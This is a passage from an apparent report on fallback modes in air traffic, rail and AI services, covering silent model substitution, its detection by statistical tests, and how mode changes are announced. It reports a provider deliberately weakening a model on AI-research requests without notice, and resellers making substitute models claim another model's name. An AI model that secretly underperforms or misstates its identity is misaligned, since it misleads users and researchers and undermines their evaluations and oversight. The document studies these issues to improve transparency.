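The first three drivers had a better chance of spotting the missing restrictions, because weekly notices listed them and drivers were supposed to report any that did not appear in the cab. But the system was designed so that safety would not depend on drivers' memory, and RAIB acknowledges that drivers may trust the display over what they have read. The fourth driver presumably remembered the notice or knew the route, neither of which depended on the faulty server.

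The control centre first responded by entering the restrictions manually after each restart and sending out a test train. It later replaced these steps with a second restart and an independent check of the data, and maintenance staff began checking daily that trains were receiving the restrictions.

### How the three cases differ

| Question | Überlingen | Joo Koon | Cambrian line |
|---|---|---|---|
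| What did staff lose? | The visual conflict alert, automatic flight matching, the distance bar and direct telephone lines | Both layers of the new train protection | Seven temporary speed restrictions |
| What did the display show? | A working radar picture, with no warning that the alert was off | A fault on the first train, but not the loss of the second layer | Every restriction in place |
| Who knew? | The controller knew the mode but was unaware that the alert was off | Staff knew about the fault but believed one layer remained | Nobody, until a driver reported a problem |
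| What did they do next? | One controller kept working alone | The control centre left the second train in automatic mode | Signallers resumed normal service |
| How long before the collision or the driver's report? | 22 minutes | More than two and a half hours | About 11 hours |

The problem at Zurich was the easiest to solve. Engineers there could have worked out what the fallback mode removed and posted a short list beside the screen for the controller. He might still have missed the conflict, but he would have had a reason to watch the upper airspace more closely or call back his colleague.

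A list would not have helped at Joo Koon, because the people who would have written it also believed that one layer of protection always remained. It would not have helped in the Hong Kong collision either, because the staff who switched to the third computer could not have known which protection it lacked. Testing unusual combinations thoroughly might have revealed the gap. If it didn't, a cautious rule would still have helped, such as keeping the following train under manual control whenever the train ahead has lost any layer.

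Once all the flags on the Cambrian line had turned green, the signallers needed information that did not pass through the faulty thread, such as a report from a train, because checking the flags more carefully would not have helped. But staff should not distrust every display. At Redcar, the signaller wrongly concluded that working equipment had failed, and a train hit a car.

In all three cases, the loss was harmless at first. The Zurich controller did not need the alert until two aircraft came into conflict. In Singapore, the old signalling protected the faulty train until it reached Pioneer, and the Welsh trains received their restrictions until the central computer restarted. The system could therefore appear to work normally after the protection had gone, which made it harder for staff to notice the loss.

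### What carries over to AI

These cases involved conventional software, but they are still relevant to AI-augmented systems. The controller in Zurich did not know that an alert was off, and how that alert had been calculated made no difference to him. If an AI system had produced it, he would have learned just as little from the words "fallback mode".

The half-second checks in the Cambrian failure had the same weakness as the solar telescope's monitor, which tests only whether the AI model responds. A status screen that gets its information from the model itself could also mislead an operator, as the signallers were misled.

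Simon French, Britain's chief inspector of rail accidents, said in a statement published with RAIB's findings that digital systems often consist of "black boxes". He warned that it can be hard to understand how each one works or might fail, especially if it was bought ready-made or came from another application. The concern applies at least as strongly to a learned model from an outside company, because even its developers may be unable to explain a particular output.

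In each of these cases, however, staff lost a definite function that was either present or absent, such as the conflict alert on the screen or the speed restriction sent to a train. A simpler program that replaces a learned one may provide the same function but perform it worse in situations that nobody can fully list. An adequate memorandum for that change would be harder to write than one for the change in Zurich. The accident records may therefore understate this difficulty with AI.

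The three cases may also overstate the danger, because the lost functions were meant to prevent collisions and many AI tools have less critical jobs. Losing SMART, for example, would leave controllers' radar and conflict alerts in place. The cases are more relevant to an AI tool that warns of conflicts or limits a vehicle's speed.

Investigators could also trace the two railway failures to specific faults. Engineers reproduced the Welsh failure by stopping one thread, and tests and re-enactments in Singapore confirmed the order in which the failures had to happen. Engineers may be able to reproduce an AI model's mistake if they have saved the model and its inputs, but reproducing the mistake may not explain it. Retraining the model to correct the mistake may also change how it behaves in other situations. An investigation of an AI failure might therefore end with less certainty about the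 cause and the remedy.

The records are good evidence that competent staff can lose a protection without realising it, and they show in detail how this happens. They do not show how often AI components will fail or how often staff will notice.

### The fallbacks that nobody investigates

These cases can't show how common the problem is even with conventional software, because investigators rarely examine a fallback that causes no trouble.

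The Cambrian line gives some idea of what is missing from the records. At 10 to 12 restarts a year, the system would have restarted about 70 times between its full commissioning in March 2011 and October 2017, and probably more, since restarts had become less frequent over time. RAIB investigated one of them. As far as anyone knows, the restrictions loaded correctly after the others, so the signallers' trust in the green flags had nearly always been justified. But that failure might have remained unknown for longer if the fourth driver had also said nothing, and an earlier one could have gone unreported.

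Suppose a control centre has 1,000 fallbacks, and staff are unaware of an important loss in 200 of them. If an accident follows 1% of those 200 and 0.1% of the other 800, there will be on average 2 accidents in the first group and 0.8 in the second. Investigators who study only accidents will find that staff were unaware in about 71% of cases, although staff were unaware in only 20% of all fallbacks. They will not see the other 198 fallbacks in which staff were unaware but no accident followed.

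Accident records can therefore exaggerate the share of fallbacks in which people lose track of the system's mode, even though the records omit nearly all of those fallbacks. They also can't show how much being unaware raises the risk. In this example, being unaware makes an accident ten times as likely, but calculating that requires knowing how many fallbacks ended safely with aware and with unaware people.

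Better records would help, but staff have to be willing to contribute to them. BFU found that some Zurich controllers did not accept the company's internal reporting scheme because they suspected that managers might use reports to punish them. Johnson believes that the Swiss authorities also missed chances to learn from two earlier near misses.

Equipment often records less about a fallback than about normal operation. Zurich recorded the main computer's radar output but not the fallback computer's, and on the Cambrian line, the most useful evidence was lost during the repair. An organisation that uses AI could avoid some of these gaps by automatically recording every fallback, including the harmless ones. Soon afterwards, it could also ask a sample of staff, without threat of punishment, which functions they had thought were still working.

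## What changes when an AI component is quietly replaced

An AI component can stop working without any visible change, because engineers often design services to keep responding when a component fails. In Zurich, the conflict alert disappeared from the display. If a simpler program had kept issuing some of the alerts, the controller would have had even less reason to suspect a change.

### What can take the AI's place

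Fixed rules can take over from the AI component, as in the conflict-warning tool described earlier. Alerts from the two programs look alike, so unless the label changes, the only sign of the switch is a missing alert when an aircraft turns.

A smaller model that replaces a larger one writes just as fluently and often answers sooner, but makes more mistakes on hard questions. If the switch happens in the middle of a conversation, it is hard to detect from style. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that a model continuing another model's conversation picks up that model's style. When Claude Haiku had written the whole conversation, a program trained to recognise models by their writing could tell that 87% of Haiku's replies were not from Claude Sonnet, a more expensive model from the same company. This fell to 54% when Haiku took over from Sonnet after four turns.

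Some systems repeat a stored answer. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) notes that Fireworks AI, which runs models for paying customers, disclosed that it uses semantic caching, which reuses a saved answer when a new question closely resembles an old one. The saved answer may have been right at the time, but it doesn't reflect anything that has changed since. An aircraft at 480 knots covers 4 nautical miles in 30 seconds, so a position stored 30 seconds ago would be off by most of a 5-mile separation. A user might notice that an answer came unusually fast or never changed, but would need a time stamp to know its age.

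Sometimes the model keeps running but loses one of its inputs, and the software fills in a default value. If a climb-prediction program stops receiving take-off masses and uses an average instead, a heavy aircraft will climb more slowly than the screen shows. The user still sees a complete prediction, and checking which model is running won't reveal the problem because the model hasn't changed.

A model can also lose its context, the earlier instructions and work that it needs to continue a task. This happened in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, between 26 March and 10 April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that engineers meant to clear the model's old reasoning once when a session resumed after an hour's break, to make resuming cheaper. A bug cleared it again on every later turn. The tool kept editing files and running commands, but with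 less and less record of why it was doing so. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices. Some also found their usage limits ran out faster, which Anthropic believes was a side effect of the same bug.

### Why results may not reveal the change

Suppose the AI version of the conflict-warning tool misses 5% of real conflicts, its rule-based substitute misses 20%, and both give the same number of false alerts. Over 20 real conflicts, the AI version will miss 1 on average and the substitute will miss 4.

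The actual numbers vary by chance. If the conflicts are independent, the substitute has a 1.2% chance (0.8²⁰) of missing none of them and a 5.8% chance (20 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁹) of missing exactly one. So it has about a 7% chance of missing at most one and looking as good as the AI.

A controller could decide to suspect a change after a certain number of misses in 20 conflicts, but no number works well:

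| Misses needed to suspect a change | Chance of suspecting the AI when it is working | Chance of not suspecting the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 7% |
| 3 | 8% | 21% |
| 4 | 2% | 41% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they depend on the controller counting every miss. In practice, a controller learns of a missed conflict only if somebody catches it another way. Counting alerts doesn't help much either, since with 40 false alerts over the same period, the total would fall only from 59 to 56.

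The biggest obstacle to noticing the replacement is time. A controller who meets one real conflict a week would take 20 weeks to meet 20 of them, while a fallback might last three hours. Most such fallbacks would end before the tool had missed anything, so operators cannot rely on outcomes to work out which program is running.

### Two faults that users noticed first

The best-documented replacements are in chatbots and programming tools, where a wrong answer is usually less dangerous than a missed conflict. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it included a router that, according to VentureBeat, assigned each prompt to one of four versions of the model, with an optional mode for harder reasoning. On 8 August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "autoswitcher" had been out of action for part of the previous day, and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. In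 the same statement, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

ChatGPT had kept answering, so users could not easily tell a broken router from a disappointing model. They had reason to be disappointed anyway. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) points out that OpenAI's leaders had long been raising expectations.

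Anthropic had a longer and more confusing episode in the same month. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces users' complaints to three faults that overlapped:

1. From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change to how the system shared out its load raised this to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
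2. From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or errors into computer code.
3. New code released on 25 August triggered an old bug in a compiler, which sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word.

The model's name stayed the same, and the stray characters were the only obvious sign of a fault. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. Their follow-up messages were then likely to go there too, so one user could get several poor answers in a row while another got none.

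Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations where users had seen problems. Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), described two of the faults on 9 September, five weeks after the first began.

Anthropic says it never lowers quality to cope with demand. Users had no good way to check this at the time, because secretly switching to a weaker model at busy hours could have led to much the same complaints.

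### Requests sent to another model on purpose

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a router that could move sensitive or emotional messages in ChatGPT to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch applied message by message and that users could find out which model was active by asking (quoted in Willison, 2025). A system that informs people only when asked is at level eight on the National Research Council's scale of automation.

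Asking a model for its name can also produce a wrong answer. In Tian's tests, DeepSeek identified itself as ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. When Tian added the kind of hidden instruction a dishonest reseller might use, every substitute gave the name of the model it had replaced. ChatGPT could answer more accurately if OpenAI gives it the correct name.

In February 2026, some users of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, discovered for themselves that an older model was answering their requests. *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2? (2026)*, a post on the forum Hacker News, describes how one user's tool became much slower one afternoon and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. OpenAI was rerouting requests that its software had linked to suspected hacking. In a statement quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on its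 developer forum, OpenAI said it planned to add notifications.

*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by the end of April, Codex showed a notice when it switched a user to a weaker model and recorded the model's name in its logs. Vaughan also found dozens of reports that ordinary programming work had triggered the switch. Before the notices, someone doing nothing wrong could have received a weaker model without knowing it.

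Anthropic went further in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. It said in the model's published documentation that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing advanced language models, without notifying the user. Researchers objected that this could distort their evaluations, as WinBuzzer (2026) reports. A researcher who tested Fable 5 on such tasks could have published a score for a deliberately weakened system.

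Anthropic apologised within days and made the change visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's announcement that flagged requests would fall back to the older Opus 4.8, with a notice every time.

Some conversations with Anthropic's newer models also switch to a different model. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the user sees a notice and that each answer from the replacement model is labeled with that model's name. A web page or file that the model reads can trigger the switch, so without the notice, a user who had asked an innocent question would be unlikely to guess what had happened.

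Software that calls these models directly through an API gets a fallback only if the developer has set one up. Otherwise, a blocked request returns a stop reason and the standard success code, so a program that checks only the code could mistake the refusal for a normal answer. Developers who do set up a fallback are presumably responsible for telling their own users about it.

### Statistical tests of which model is running

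A customer who doesn't trust the label can test the answers. In model equality testing, Gao and colleagues send the same prompts to a service and to the model it is supposed to run, and collect several answers from each. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which the two have the same character or word fragment. They then calculate

distance = average matches within the model's answers + average matches within the service's answers − 2 × average matches between the two sets.

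If these averages are 12, 12 and 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To find out whether 6 is unusually large, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate the distance, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give 6 or more, the service is probably not running the stated model in its original form.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically detected a compressed or otherwise altered model 77.4% of the time. It detected every complete swap between models except some within Meta's Llama family, where it caught about three-quarters. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per test. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the models Meta had published, and one service's answers differed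 about as much as GPT-3.5's did.

The measured distance was only moderately related to differences in accuracy on programming problems, so a difference isn't necessarily a decline. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, also co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

#### When only some requests go elsewhere

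Model equality testing is much weaker if a service replaces the model for only a fraction of requests. If a share ρ of the answers comes from another model, the expected distance is ρ² times what it would be for a complete swap, so replacing 10% of the answers produces only 1% of that distance.

In *API-TAIL*, Mei and colleagues (2026) look for individual answers that the stated model would have been unlikely to write. They use their own copy of the model to calculate how surprising each answer is, in standard deviations from what the model would typically produce. After adjusting for settings that affect all the answers, such as how much randomness the provider allows, they count the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. In their main tests, a service failed if it had more than five to eight such answers out of 200, depending on the model and the type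 of request.

When 10% of 200 requests went to another model, this test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged ordinary honest services in at most 6.9% of audits. Mei and colleagues compared it with model equality testing, adapted to allow for the same range of honest settings, which detected none of the 10% substitutions in the comparison.

The new test needs a copy of the model, so customers can't use it on closed models such as Claude or GPT. It also flagged one honest service in at least 79% of audits because that service adds its own instructions to every prompt, a practice it discloses. The test was also poor at detecting the previous release of the same model. In one setting with long answers, it detected that substitute at most 7% of the time, even when the substitute handled a quarter of the requests. This is a serious limitation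 for fallbacks, because the previous release is an obvious backup.

#### When the switch happens during a conversation

A model's answers depend on what came earlier in the conversation, so a test that ignores this can indicate that a model was replaced when it wasn't. Tian took nine models that had not been replaced and compared their answers in long conversations with answers they had given in new ones. In at least 55% of trials for each model, a standard model equality test wrongly indicated that the model had changed.

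Tian's alternative, LINEUP, sends the whole conversation to the official model several times and ranks the service's reply among the official replies by how typical it is. With four official replies, a genuine reply has a one in five chance of ranking as the least typical. The chance of four genuine replies in a row ranking as the least typical is about one in 625.

On two closed models, the test wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions and detected 81% of substitutions after four replies. For Claude Sonnet, the test required sixteen official replies, which cost about $0.45.

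LINEUP is a good way to check a reseller against the official provider, but it would have helped little with Anthropic's faults in 2025, because the official replies could have come from the faulty servers. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing a service with its own earlier answers, which avoids this problem if somebody saved enough of those answers while the service was working properly.

Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models (2026)*, a study of unofficial resellers, used model equality testing and another method of identifying models. It found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave detectably different answers from the official one on two sets of questions. But it warns that a pass covers only the answers tested and does not certify the service.

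### Comparing the checks

Statistical tests are most useful to outsiders. An organisation that runs its own system, or has an honest supplier, has cheaper ways to find out what is answering:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Status flag | A switch that the system makes deliberately | A fault that the system doesn't detect |
| Logged model version | GPT-5.2 answering in place of GPT-5.3-Codex | The right model with a wrong setting, a missing input or lost context |
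| Fixed test inputs | Any change that affects the answers to those inputs | A fault that affects few requests or only long sessions |
| Statistical test | A change in the general pattern of answers, even without honest logs | A rare substitute, or one closely related to the original |

A status flag is reliable only if it gets its information from the component producing the answers, which was not the case on the Cambrian line. The logged model version should also come from that component and accompany each answer, because a setting that names the intended model may not show which one replied. Tian points out that a dishonest reseller can forge the record, but inside a control room accidental error is a much greater concern.

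Fixed test inputs are the best of these checks for the conflict-warning tool. Engineers could replay 100 recorded conflicts, rather than wait two years for 100 real ones, and investigate if the tool missed more than 10. They would raise a false alarm about 1% of the time and overlook the substitute about 0.6% of the time. If the AI always gives the same output for the same input, comparing its answers with saved ones is even better, because a single difference would show that something had changed.

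Test prompts work less well for a fault that affects only some requests. When Anthropic's router was misdirecting 0.8% of requests, there was a 45% chance that 100 independent test prompts would all reach the right servers. The context bug in Claude Code appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a test that opened a new session each time would never have triggered it. An unrelated change also hid the bug from most of the staff who were testing the tool.

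After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it would continuously test quality on the systems that serve its customers. That was sensible, but the 2026 bug was in how Claude Code managed conversations, and the underlying model was working normally. Tests therefore have to cover the whole system people use, including the programs that prepare the model's inputs and display its answers.

### The case for switching without notice

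The most obvious reason to replace an AI component automatically is to keep the service running. In July 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex was failing intermittently at the company that supplied it to GitHub, a platform for programmers. GitHub automatically rerouted traffic to reduce the disruption (GitHub, 2026). Programmers presumably preferred this to more errors, and if the rerouted requests went to another copy of the same model, notifying programmers about each one would not have been useful.

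Notices can also distract. If the conflict-warning tool fell back 50 times in a shift, for two seconds each time, a message for every fallback would draw the controller's attention away from the aircraft. When a person shows signs of acute distress, ChatGPT reroutes the conversation to a model better suited to it (OpenAI, 2025). A technical announcement at that moment might do more harm than good.

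Anthropic had a security reason for hiding the limits on Fable 5. It argued that people can probe a safeguard they can see, so a visible one has to be more robust and takes longer to build, while a hidden one can be narrower and affect fewer legitimate users. This trade-off is real, but it does not apply to a fallback for equipment failure, because an air traffic controller is not trying to defeat the conflict-warning tool.

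The need for continuity doesn't justify switching to a substitute without telling users, because the service would continue just as well with a notice. The argument that a notice would distract users is better, but it holds only if the substitute is equivalent in every way that matters to them. If the substitute misses four times as many conflicts, a controller who knew this could, for example, watch turning aircraft more closely.

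Providers can also misjudge whether a new version is equivalent to the old one. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code after its tests showed only a slight loss of intelligence. It announced the change in the tool, but users soon complained that it seemed less capable, and Anthropic reversed the change a month later. In April it added an instruction to keep answers short, after several weeks of testing had shown no decline. A broader set of tests then found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days. Anthropic knows its own models well. An organisation that buys a model from someone else will usually be less able to judge whether its users need to know about a substitute.

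A fault is also harder to find when users aren't told what changed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) says users reported very different symptoms depending on when they used the tool and which features they relied on. If they had known about each change, they could at least have said which one came before the trouble.

In a statement to Fortune (2026), Anthropic rejected the suggestion that it had not been open about these problems and said it had documented the causes in full. The documentation was indeed full and unusually detailed, but Anthropic published it after the fixes, too late to help programmers decide during those weeks how carefully to check the tool's work.

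## How a change of mode should be announced, and how control returns

The programmers whose AI models changed without warning received too few notices. Air traffic controllers more often complain of too many alerts, and some air traffic services have responded by switching alerts off. Designers of fallback modes therefore have to decide which mode changes to announce.

### Every change, or only the ones that matter?

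The case for announcing every change is that designers can't reliably predict which ones will matter. The supplier in Singapore didn't know that its second layer of protection could disappear. A loss that is harmless when it happens can become dangerous an hour later. Controllers can also take silence to mean that the mode is the same, but only if every change produces a notice.

The case for announcing only the mode changes that alter what the operator must do is that people stop paying attention to notices that rarely matter. In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li examined 315 short-term conflict alerts from an air traffic system in West Africa, all but two of which were false. In 229 cases the system had mistaken one aircraft for two because it failed to match the aircraft's radar position with its broadcast position.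 Of 26 controllers surveyed, 19 said that false alerts increased their workload. Seven said they inhibited the alarms, while the other 19 said they analysed each one before acknowledging it.

Diack and colleagues attribute the inhibiting to how often the alarms sounded. But 315 alerts in 11 months is only about one a day, so the controllers may have stopped checking mainly because the alerts were almost always wrong. That would mean people can start ignoring even rare notices if they never need to act on them. The survey was small, and the researchers found no incident linked to a false or missed alert.

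The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) has collected examples of alerts being switched off. Its conference working paper *Deactivation of Safety Nets* (2025) describes an approach control unit that turned off its conflict alert because technicians couldn't adjust it to the unit's separation rules. A South American service used a ringing telephone sound for every kind of safety alert, and turned it off because it would have rung all day. An earlier version of the paper (2024) also reports that controllers in some countries can turn off route-deviation alerts during thunderstorms, when many aircraft leave their planned routes.

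Even a correct alert may give controllers no new information. In an American study that IFATCA cites, controllers had acted before the alert in 67% of the situations examined.

This evidence concerns warnings about aircraft, and a notice that the mode has changed is at least true. But the effect on attention is probably similar. Suppose controllers miss 40% of important mode changes when every change sounds an alarm, and only 5% when the alarm is reserved for important ones. Suppose also that designers wrongly classify a share m of the important changes as unimportant, so that those make no sound. Controllers then miss

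m + 0.05(1 − m)

of the important changes under the selective policy. If m is 10%, they miss 14.5%, far fewer than 40%. The selective policy is worse only if m is above about 37%. These figures are invented, but they show what the dispute depends on: how quickly people tire of notices, and how well designers can tell which changes matter.

Designers can avoid much of this dispute by separating what the system displays from what interrupts people. IFATCA's 2025 paper proposes that controllers should be able to silence an alert's sound but not remove the visual alert, which would stay until someone had resolved the problem. The sound would return after a short time if the problem continued. Similarly, a status display could show every mode change and make a sound only when the change removes a protection or alters the operator's task. Operators could then still see an important change that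 the designers had misclassified as minor.

"Alters the operator's task" should be read broadly. It would cover the Zurich controller's loss of an alert, even though the controller only had to watch more closely as a result. Very short fallbacks rarely need an audible signal, but an engineer should be told if they become frequent.

IFATCA would also stop controllers, managers and technicians from switching off a safety alert on the spur of the moment. The paper also proposes fixing false alerts, and the rule is sensible only if somebody does so, because otherwise controllers would have to work with an alert they have learned to ignore.

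### Rewriting a vague notice

A useful notice contains the new mode, the functions lost, the action required and the time available. The memorandum at Zurich named the mode but not what it removed. The conflict-warning tool described earlier, which falls back from AI to fixed rules, could have the same problem:

| Part of the notice | Vague version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| New mode | "System in fallback mode" | "CONFLICT WARNING: RULES since 14:05" |
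| Functions lost | Missing | "May miss conflicts when aircraft turn" |
| Action required | Missing | "Check the path yourself before approving a turn" |
| Time available | Missing | "Applies now. Next update 14:20" |

The first line names the tool, because a controller may use several, and repeats the label on the permanent status display. The second line describes aircraft the controller can pick out on the screen, because "reduced performance", though also true, wouldn't show them where to look.

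The last line of the announcement depends on the kind of change. In the controller's case, the warnings get worse immediately, so there is no time to prepare. In a self-driving car, the line would give the seconds left before the car starts to stop, and for planned engineering work it would give the start and finish times. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Federal Aviation Administration standard under which early warnings should allow for the time a user needs to adjust to the new workload.

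The notice also has to reach someone who is looking elsewhere. Mavridou and colleagues quote an American regulation that requires warnings and cautions to get attention through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing.

A controller with twenty aircraft on the screen won't read a list of twelve missing functions, so the notice should start with the most dangerous loss, and the rest can go on a printed card. If nobody can list all the weaknesses of a simpler fallback program, the notice can include the known ones, and controllers can learn in training that there may be others.

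Designers could run a simple test of the wording by showing the notice to controllers in a simulator, pointing to several pairs of aircraft, and asking which pairs they can still rely on the tool to warn them about. If many controllers answer wrongly, the notice needs rewriting, even if they all remember seeing it.

### How train drivers acknowledge a change

The European Train Control System (ETCS) supervises trains through a display in the cab and requires drivers to respond to some mode changes. The *Generic ETCS Driver's Handbook* describes how this works. The European Union Agency for Railways wrote the handbook because there was no harmonised manual, and presented an updated version in March 2026.

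One of the modes is On Sight, in which the track ahead may be occupied and the driver is responsible for checking it. ERA's *On Sight (OS)* sets out the change:

1. As the train approaches the area, a symbol on the display asks the driver to acknowledge the new mode.
2. The mode changes when the driver acknowledges it or when the train reaches the area, whichever comes first.
3. If the driver hasn't acknowledged within five seconds of the change, the train applies its service brake.
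4. The brake releases once the driver acknowledges, unless something else also triggered it.

In this mode the driver must go slowly enough to stop within the track they can see is clear. At 30 km/h, a train covers about 42 m in five seconds, so a driver who misses the symbol doesn't get far before the brakes come on.

This is a good design because a driver who misses the notice is normally delayed, not put in danger. But pressing a button doesn't prove that the driver has understood the change, and an action repeated every day can become automatic. The procedure for another mode, Staff Responsible, is stricter. ERA's *Staff responsible (SR)* requires the driver to hold the button for two seconds, which makes an accidental press less likely. On some lines, the driver must first receive authorisation and check the speed limit. Checking the limit is better evidence of understanding than pressing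 the button, because the driver needs to know the limit to drive in the new mode.

ERA's *Degraded situations (DEG)* pairs many fault messages with an action. For example, "Route unsuitable - loading gauge" means the train is too large for the line ahead, and the driver must stop and inform the signaller. If automatic train operation fails, the display shows "ATO Failure" and removes every other indication about automatic operation, so there is no sign that any of it still works. The equipment should also try to sound a warning for five seconds.

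The indication for having no radio connection is weaker. The display has one symbol for a working connection and another for a lost one, but shows nothing when there is no connection. The driver has to notice an empty space, just as the pilots had to notice that their glideslope indicator had disappeared.

An air traffic tool can't stop aircraft the way the brake stops a train, so if a controller doesn't acknowledge a fallback, the tool could alert a supervisor instead. The supervisor could then offer help or limit the traffic entering the sector.

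### How a car asks its driver to take over

When a driver has to take over from a car that drives itself on motorways, they may be watching a film. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out how the car must alert them. If a failure leaves the system unable to meet the regulation's requirements, it must immediately issue a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take control. The car normally keeps driving itself in the meantime. Any film or game on its built-in screens stops at once, and a picture of hands on a steering wheel shows the driver what to do.

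The request for the driver to take over must include a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. Within four seconds it must become more insistent, and it must include a vibration if the car is moving. If the failure is severe, the car can begin stopping immediately instead of waiting the usual ten seconds.

In an ordinary handover, once a request is under way, the driver can take over by holding the wheel while the system confirms that they are attentive, for example because they are looking at the road. Just touching the wheel is not enough. The driver can also override the system by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. These checks are stronger than a button press, but a driver who is looking at the road may not yet understand the traffic.

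The regulation also bans an automatic change from self-driving to a lesser function that keeps steering or controlling the speed. This prevents a driver from taking the wheel believing they have full control when the car is still doing part of the driving, or from relying on the car for a part it has stopped doing. Emergency braking and similar safety functions stay on. The ban is open to dispute, since a car that can still hold its lane may be safer than one that can't. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*, a record of United Nations vehicle negotiations, lists a December 2025 proposal by Germany and the United Kingdom to let automated driving fall back to assisted driving under newer rules.

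When the system switches off, the regulation lets the car signal this by removing the symbol that showed it was on. This is another case where the cue is something disappearing. The car must make a sound at the same time, unless it already made one when it asked the driver to take over.

### How long people need

Most drivers can take the wheel within ten seconds, but some can't. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies and found that average takeover times were typically about 2.7 seconds. Many of those studies put drivers in urgent situations. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator with no deadline for taking over. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds when drivers had only been monitoring the car and 6.1 seconds when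 they had been reading.

Under Regulation 157, a car travelling at 130 km/h would wait at least ten seconds for the driver to take over, then need about nine more to stop at the normal maximum braking rate. A driver who needed 26 seconds would find the car already stationary, perhaps in a motorway lane. The rule gives the typical driver enough time to take over but relies on the automatic stop for the slowest drivers.

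Drivers also need longer to drive well again than to take the wheel. *Transition to manual* (Merat et al., 2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after automation handed back control. The ten-second rule doesn't cover this period, so a car should ideally make the request well before a difficult junction or roadworks. For events known in advance, the regulation requires the car to make the request early enough that it can still stop before reaching them if nobody responds.

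Air traffic controllers work on a longer timescale. The American study that IFATCA cites estimated that it takes at least 20 seconds for a controller to recognise an alert, decide what to do and tell the pilot, and for the aircraft to respond. In practice, controllers took a median of about 88 seconds to give an instruction, apparently because they often waited to see how the situation developed.

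| Task | Time people took or needed | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Driver resumes control of a car | About 2 to 26 seconds | At least 10 seconds before the car starts to stop, unless the failure is severe |
| Driver steadies the steering | About 35 to 40 seconds | No separate limit |
| Controller responds to a conflict alert | At least 20 seconds, including the aircraft's response; median 88 seconds before an instruction | 2 minutes before the loss of separation in one European system |

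If controllers using that European system waited 88 seconds, the pilot and aircraft would have about half a minute to respond. But these controllers were already managing the traffic when the alert sounded. A controller whose AI tool has just failed must also work out what the tool had been doing, which could take considerably longer. Car studies are a poor guide to that delay, so an air traffic service would need to measure it in its own simulator.

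### Returning to AI-assisted operation

A repaired AI component may have less information about the situation than the person who managed without it. Suppose that during an outage, a controller clears an aircraft to climb to 35,000 feet, but the conflict-warning tool still has the old limit of 31,000. When the tool returns, it will predict that the aircraft will level off at 31,000 and may not warn of a conflict with another aircraft at 33,000, even though it is working normally.

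A safer return has four steps:

1. Engineers confirm that the cause of the failure has gone.
2. The AI loads current data and runs in the background while the fallback stays in charge. Software checks that the AI has every clearance and restriction issued during the outage.
3. The system offers to return to AI mode and lists what will change. The operator accepts when the workload allows.
4. The display names the new mode and the restored functions, so the operator knows which extra checks can stop.

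The check in the second step has to use an independent source. On the Cambrian line, asking the signallers to accept the return would have changed nothing, because the screen they checked showed old data.

Some rules already require people to take part in the return to normal operation. Under Regulation 157, a car's automation can start only if the driver deliberately activates it, a self-check succeeds and no failure affects its safe operation. After a stopping manoeuvre, the driver must also restart the car before the automation can be activated again. If a train fails to change between signalling levels, ERA requires the driver to check that the correct level is selected before restarting. Mavridou and colleagues quote an industrial robot standard that requires a deliberate restart from outside the area people share with the robot, so that the robot can't start moving while someone is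 within reach.

These rules matter because an automatic return can confuse people as much as the original failure did. A driver who has taken over and feels the wheel move may think the steering is faulty. A controller who believes the conflict-warning tool is still using its fallback rules may dismiss a correct alert about a turning aircraft, because those rules don't predict turns. If the system switches back and forth, the operator may give up tracking the mode.

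However, a busy controller who is asked to accept the return of the alerts may put it off and work for another hour without the better warnings. A tool that only warns can therefore reasonably restore its alerts automatically, with a clear notice, once the data have passed their checks. A component that controls a vehicle should wait for the operator to accept, because it can be dangerous for both of them to control the vehicle at once.

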